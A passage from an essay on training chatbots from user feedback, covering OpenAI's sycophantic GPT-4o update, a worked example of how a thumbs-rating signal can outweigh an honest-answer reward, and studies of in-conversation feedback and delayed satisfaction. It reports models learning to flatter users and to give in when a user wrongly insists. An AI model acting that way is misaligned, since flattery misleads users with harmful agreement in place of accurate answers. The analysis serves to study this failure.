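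The company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. It believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer leads by 0.38. If it makes up 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and training will push the model towards flattery even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher.

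OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

This is the best-documented case of user feedback contributing to a harmful change in a widely used chatbot, but it doesn't show that thumbs ratings alone caused the change. OpenAI says each factor "may have played a part" and that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. It still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

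Comparisons might not have prevented the flattery. They remove the effect of a person's standard drifting over time, but a liking for praise isn't drift, and it could affect a choice between two answers as easily as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. OpenAI's A/B tests can also include side-by-side preferences, but the company doesn't say which measures favoured the update, so its account gives no evidence that either format protects better against flattery.

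### Feedback inside conversations

Users also tell a chatbot what was wrong with its answer, in messages such as "make it shorter" or "that's not what I asked". These messages contain more information than a thumbs-down, and people write them for their own benefit, without thinking of them as feedback.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for this kind of feedback in two collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They tested whether a model learns more from the content of users' feedback, such as a request for clarification, than from whether the users were pleased or displeased. Using the content improved results on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. This may be because a short complaint about a long answer covers only a small part of what is wrong with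 it, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

Later methods are designed to extract more from each message. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) has a language model turn users' replies into instructions, such as "use metric units", and rewrite the original answer to follow them. The method ignores small talk and new questions. It also extracts nothing from satisfied users who make no suggestion, so the model learns mostly from complaints.

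*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the reply without a separate rewriting step. Its method, SDPO, compares how probable the model finds each word of its answer before and after seeing the user's next message:

$$A_t=\ln\frac{P(\text{word}_t\mid\text{conversation and reply})}{P(\text{word}_t\mid\text{conversation})}$$

Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely. Suppose the model gave the greeting "Dear Sir" a probability of 20%, and the user then complains that the email is too formal. If the probability falls to 5% when the model takes the complaint into account, A is ln(0.05/0.20), or about −1.4, and the model learns to use the phrase less. If the user instead asks for 27 times 4, the probability should hardly change. In a test with Qwen3-8B, A stayed close to zero after unrelated messages, so the method doesn't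 need a person to sort feedback from ordinary conversation.

This method relies on the model to interpret the reply correctly, and it has no obvious way to tell a justified complaint from an unjustified one. If a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is mistaken, a model that tends to give in will then assign that answer a lower probability. Training on that change would make the model agree sooner, which is another way to produce sycophancy.

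A model that can find its own mistakes might not need user feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tests this by having a model revise answers twice, once with the user's feedback and once with only the conversation. It concludes that users notice things models miss. However, one of its measures is whether the revised answer resolves the user's complaint, which favors the revision written with that complaint available. The study also checks whether feedback would be useful to people in general or reflects one person's taste. This matters for training because a request for shorter answers may suit only the user who made it.

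### What people choose and what they approve of later

People choose which search result to click after reading its title and snippet, before they have seen the page, so their choice may not match what they would think of the page itself. In the second part of Joachims and colleagues' study, comparisons inferred from clicks matched judges' preferences between snippets 83.1% of the time and between the pages themselves 78.2% of the time. The difference could be due to chance, but its direction is what one would expect if some snippets make pages look better than they are.

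A person's next action can correct a misleading choice. The rule that a later click beats an earlier one matched preferences between snippets 46.9% of the time, no better than chance, but matched preferences between pages 64.3% of the time. This difference wasn't significant either. A likely reason for it is that people who open a disappointing page go back and try another, so their second click reflects what they saw on the first page.

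A flattered chatbot user may have no such moment of disappointment. Bad advice can take weeks to show its effects, and the user may never connect them with the chatbot. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. PrefRec's longer histories don't solve this problem, because people can return to an app every day and still wish they used it less.

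Developers could ask users some time later whether an answer had helped. This loses the main advantage of logs, that nobody has to answer questions, but it needn't involve many people. With replies from 400 randomly chosen users, a developer could estimate the share who were satisfied to within about five percentage points. If users who gave a thumbs-up were no more satisfied a month later than the rest, the developer would know not to train on those ratings.
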